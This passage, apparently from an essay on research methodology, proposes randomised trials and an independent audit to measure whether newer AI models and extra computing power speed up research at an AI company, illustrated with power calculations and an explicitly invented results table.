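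The trial could be small if the effect is as large as employees believe. Suppose the natural log of a team's output has a standard deviation of 0.5, and team-periods are independent. To detect a doubling of output with 80% power, the company would need about nine team-periods in each condition. To detect a 20% rise, it would need about 118. A modest trial could therefore distinguish the large gains that Cotra's argument requires from small ones.

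The company could also randomise how much computing power each team gets for experiments. In the invented results below, each team has either old or new AI models, and either its usual computing power or twice as much.

| Useful results per team | Usual computing power | Twice the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| AI models from October 2025 | 10 | 13 |
| Current AI models | 14 | 20 |

Better AI adds four results with the usual computing power and seven with twice as much. The trial would show how much the effect of better AI depends on computing power, which Tadepalli and Cotra have to assume. Budget records and interviews with the people who approved the extra computing power might show why the company bought it, which the trial would not.

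A few weeks is too short to see whether quicker experiments lead to better models a year later. To find out, Anthropic could record where each improvement in a new model came from, how long people and AI spent on it, and how much computing power it used. An independent auditor could then check whether the teams with better AI had produced more of the improvements that lasted. The auditor would need access to unredacted records, but could publish the size of the effect without revealing the methods behind it.
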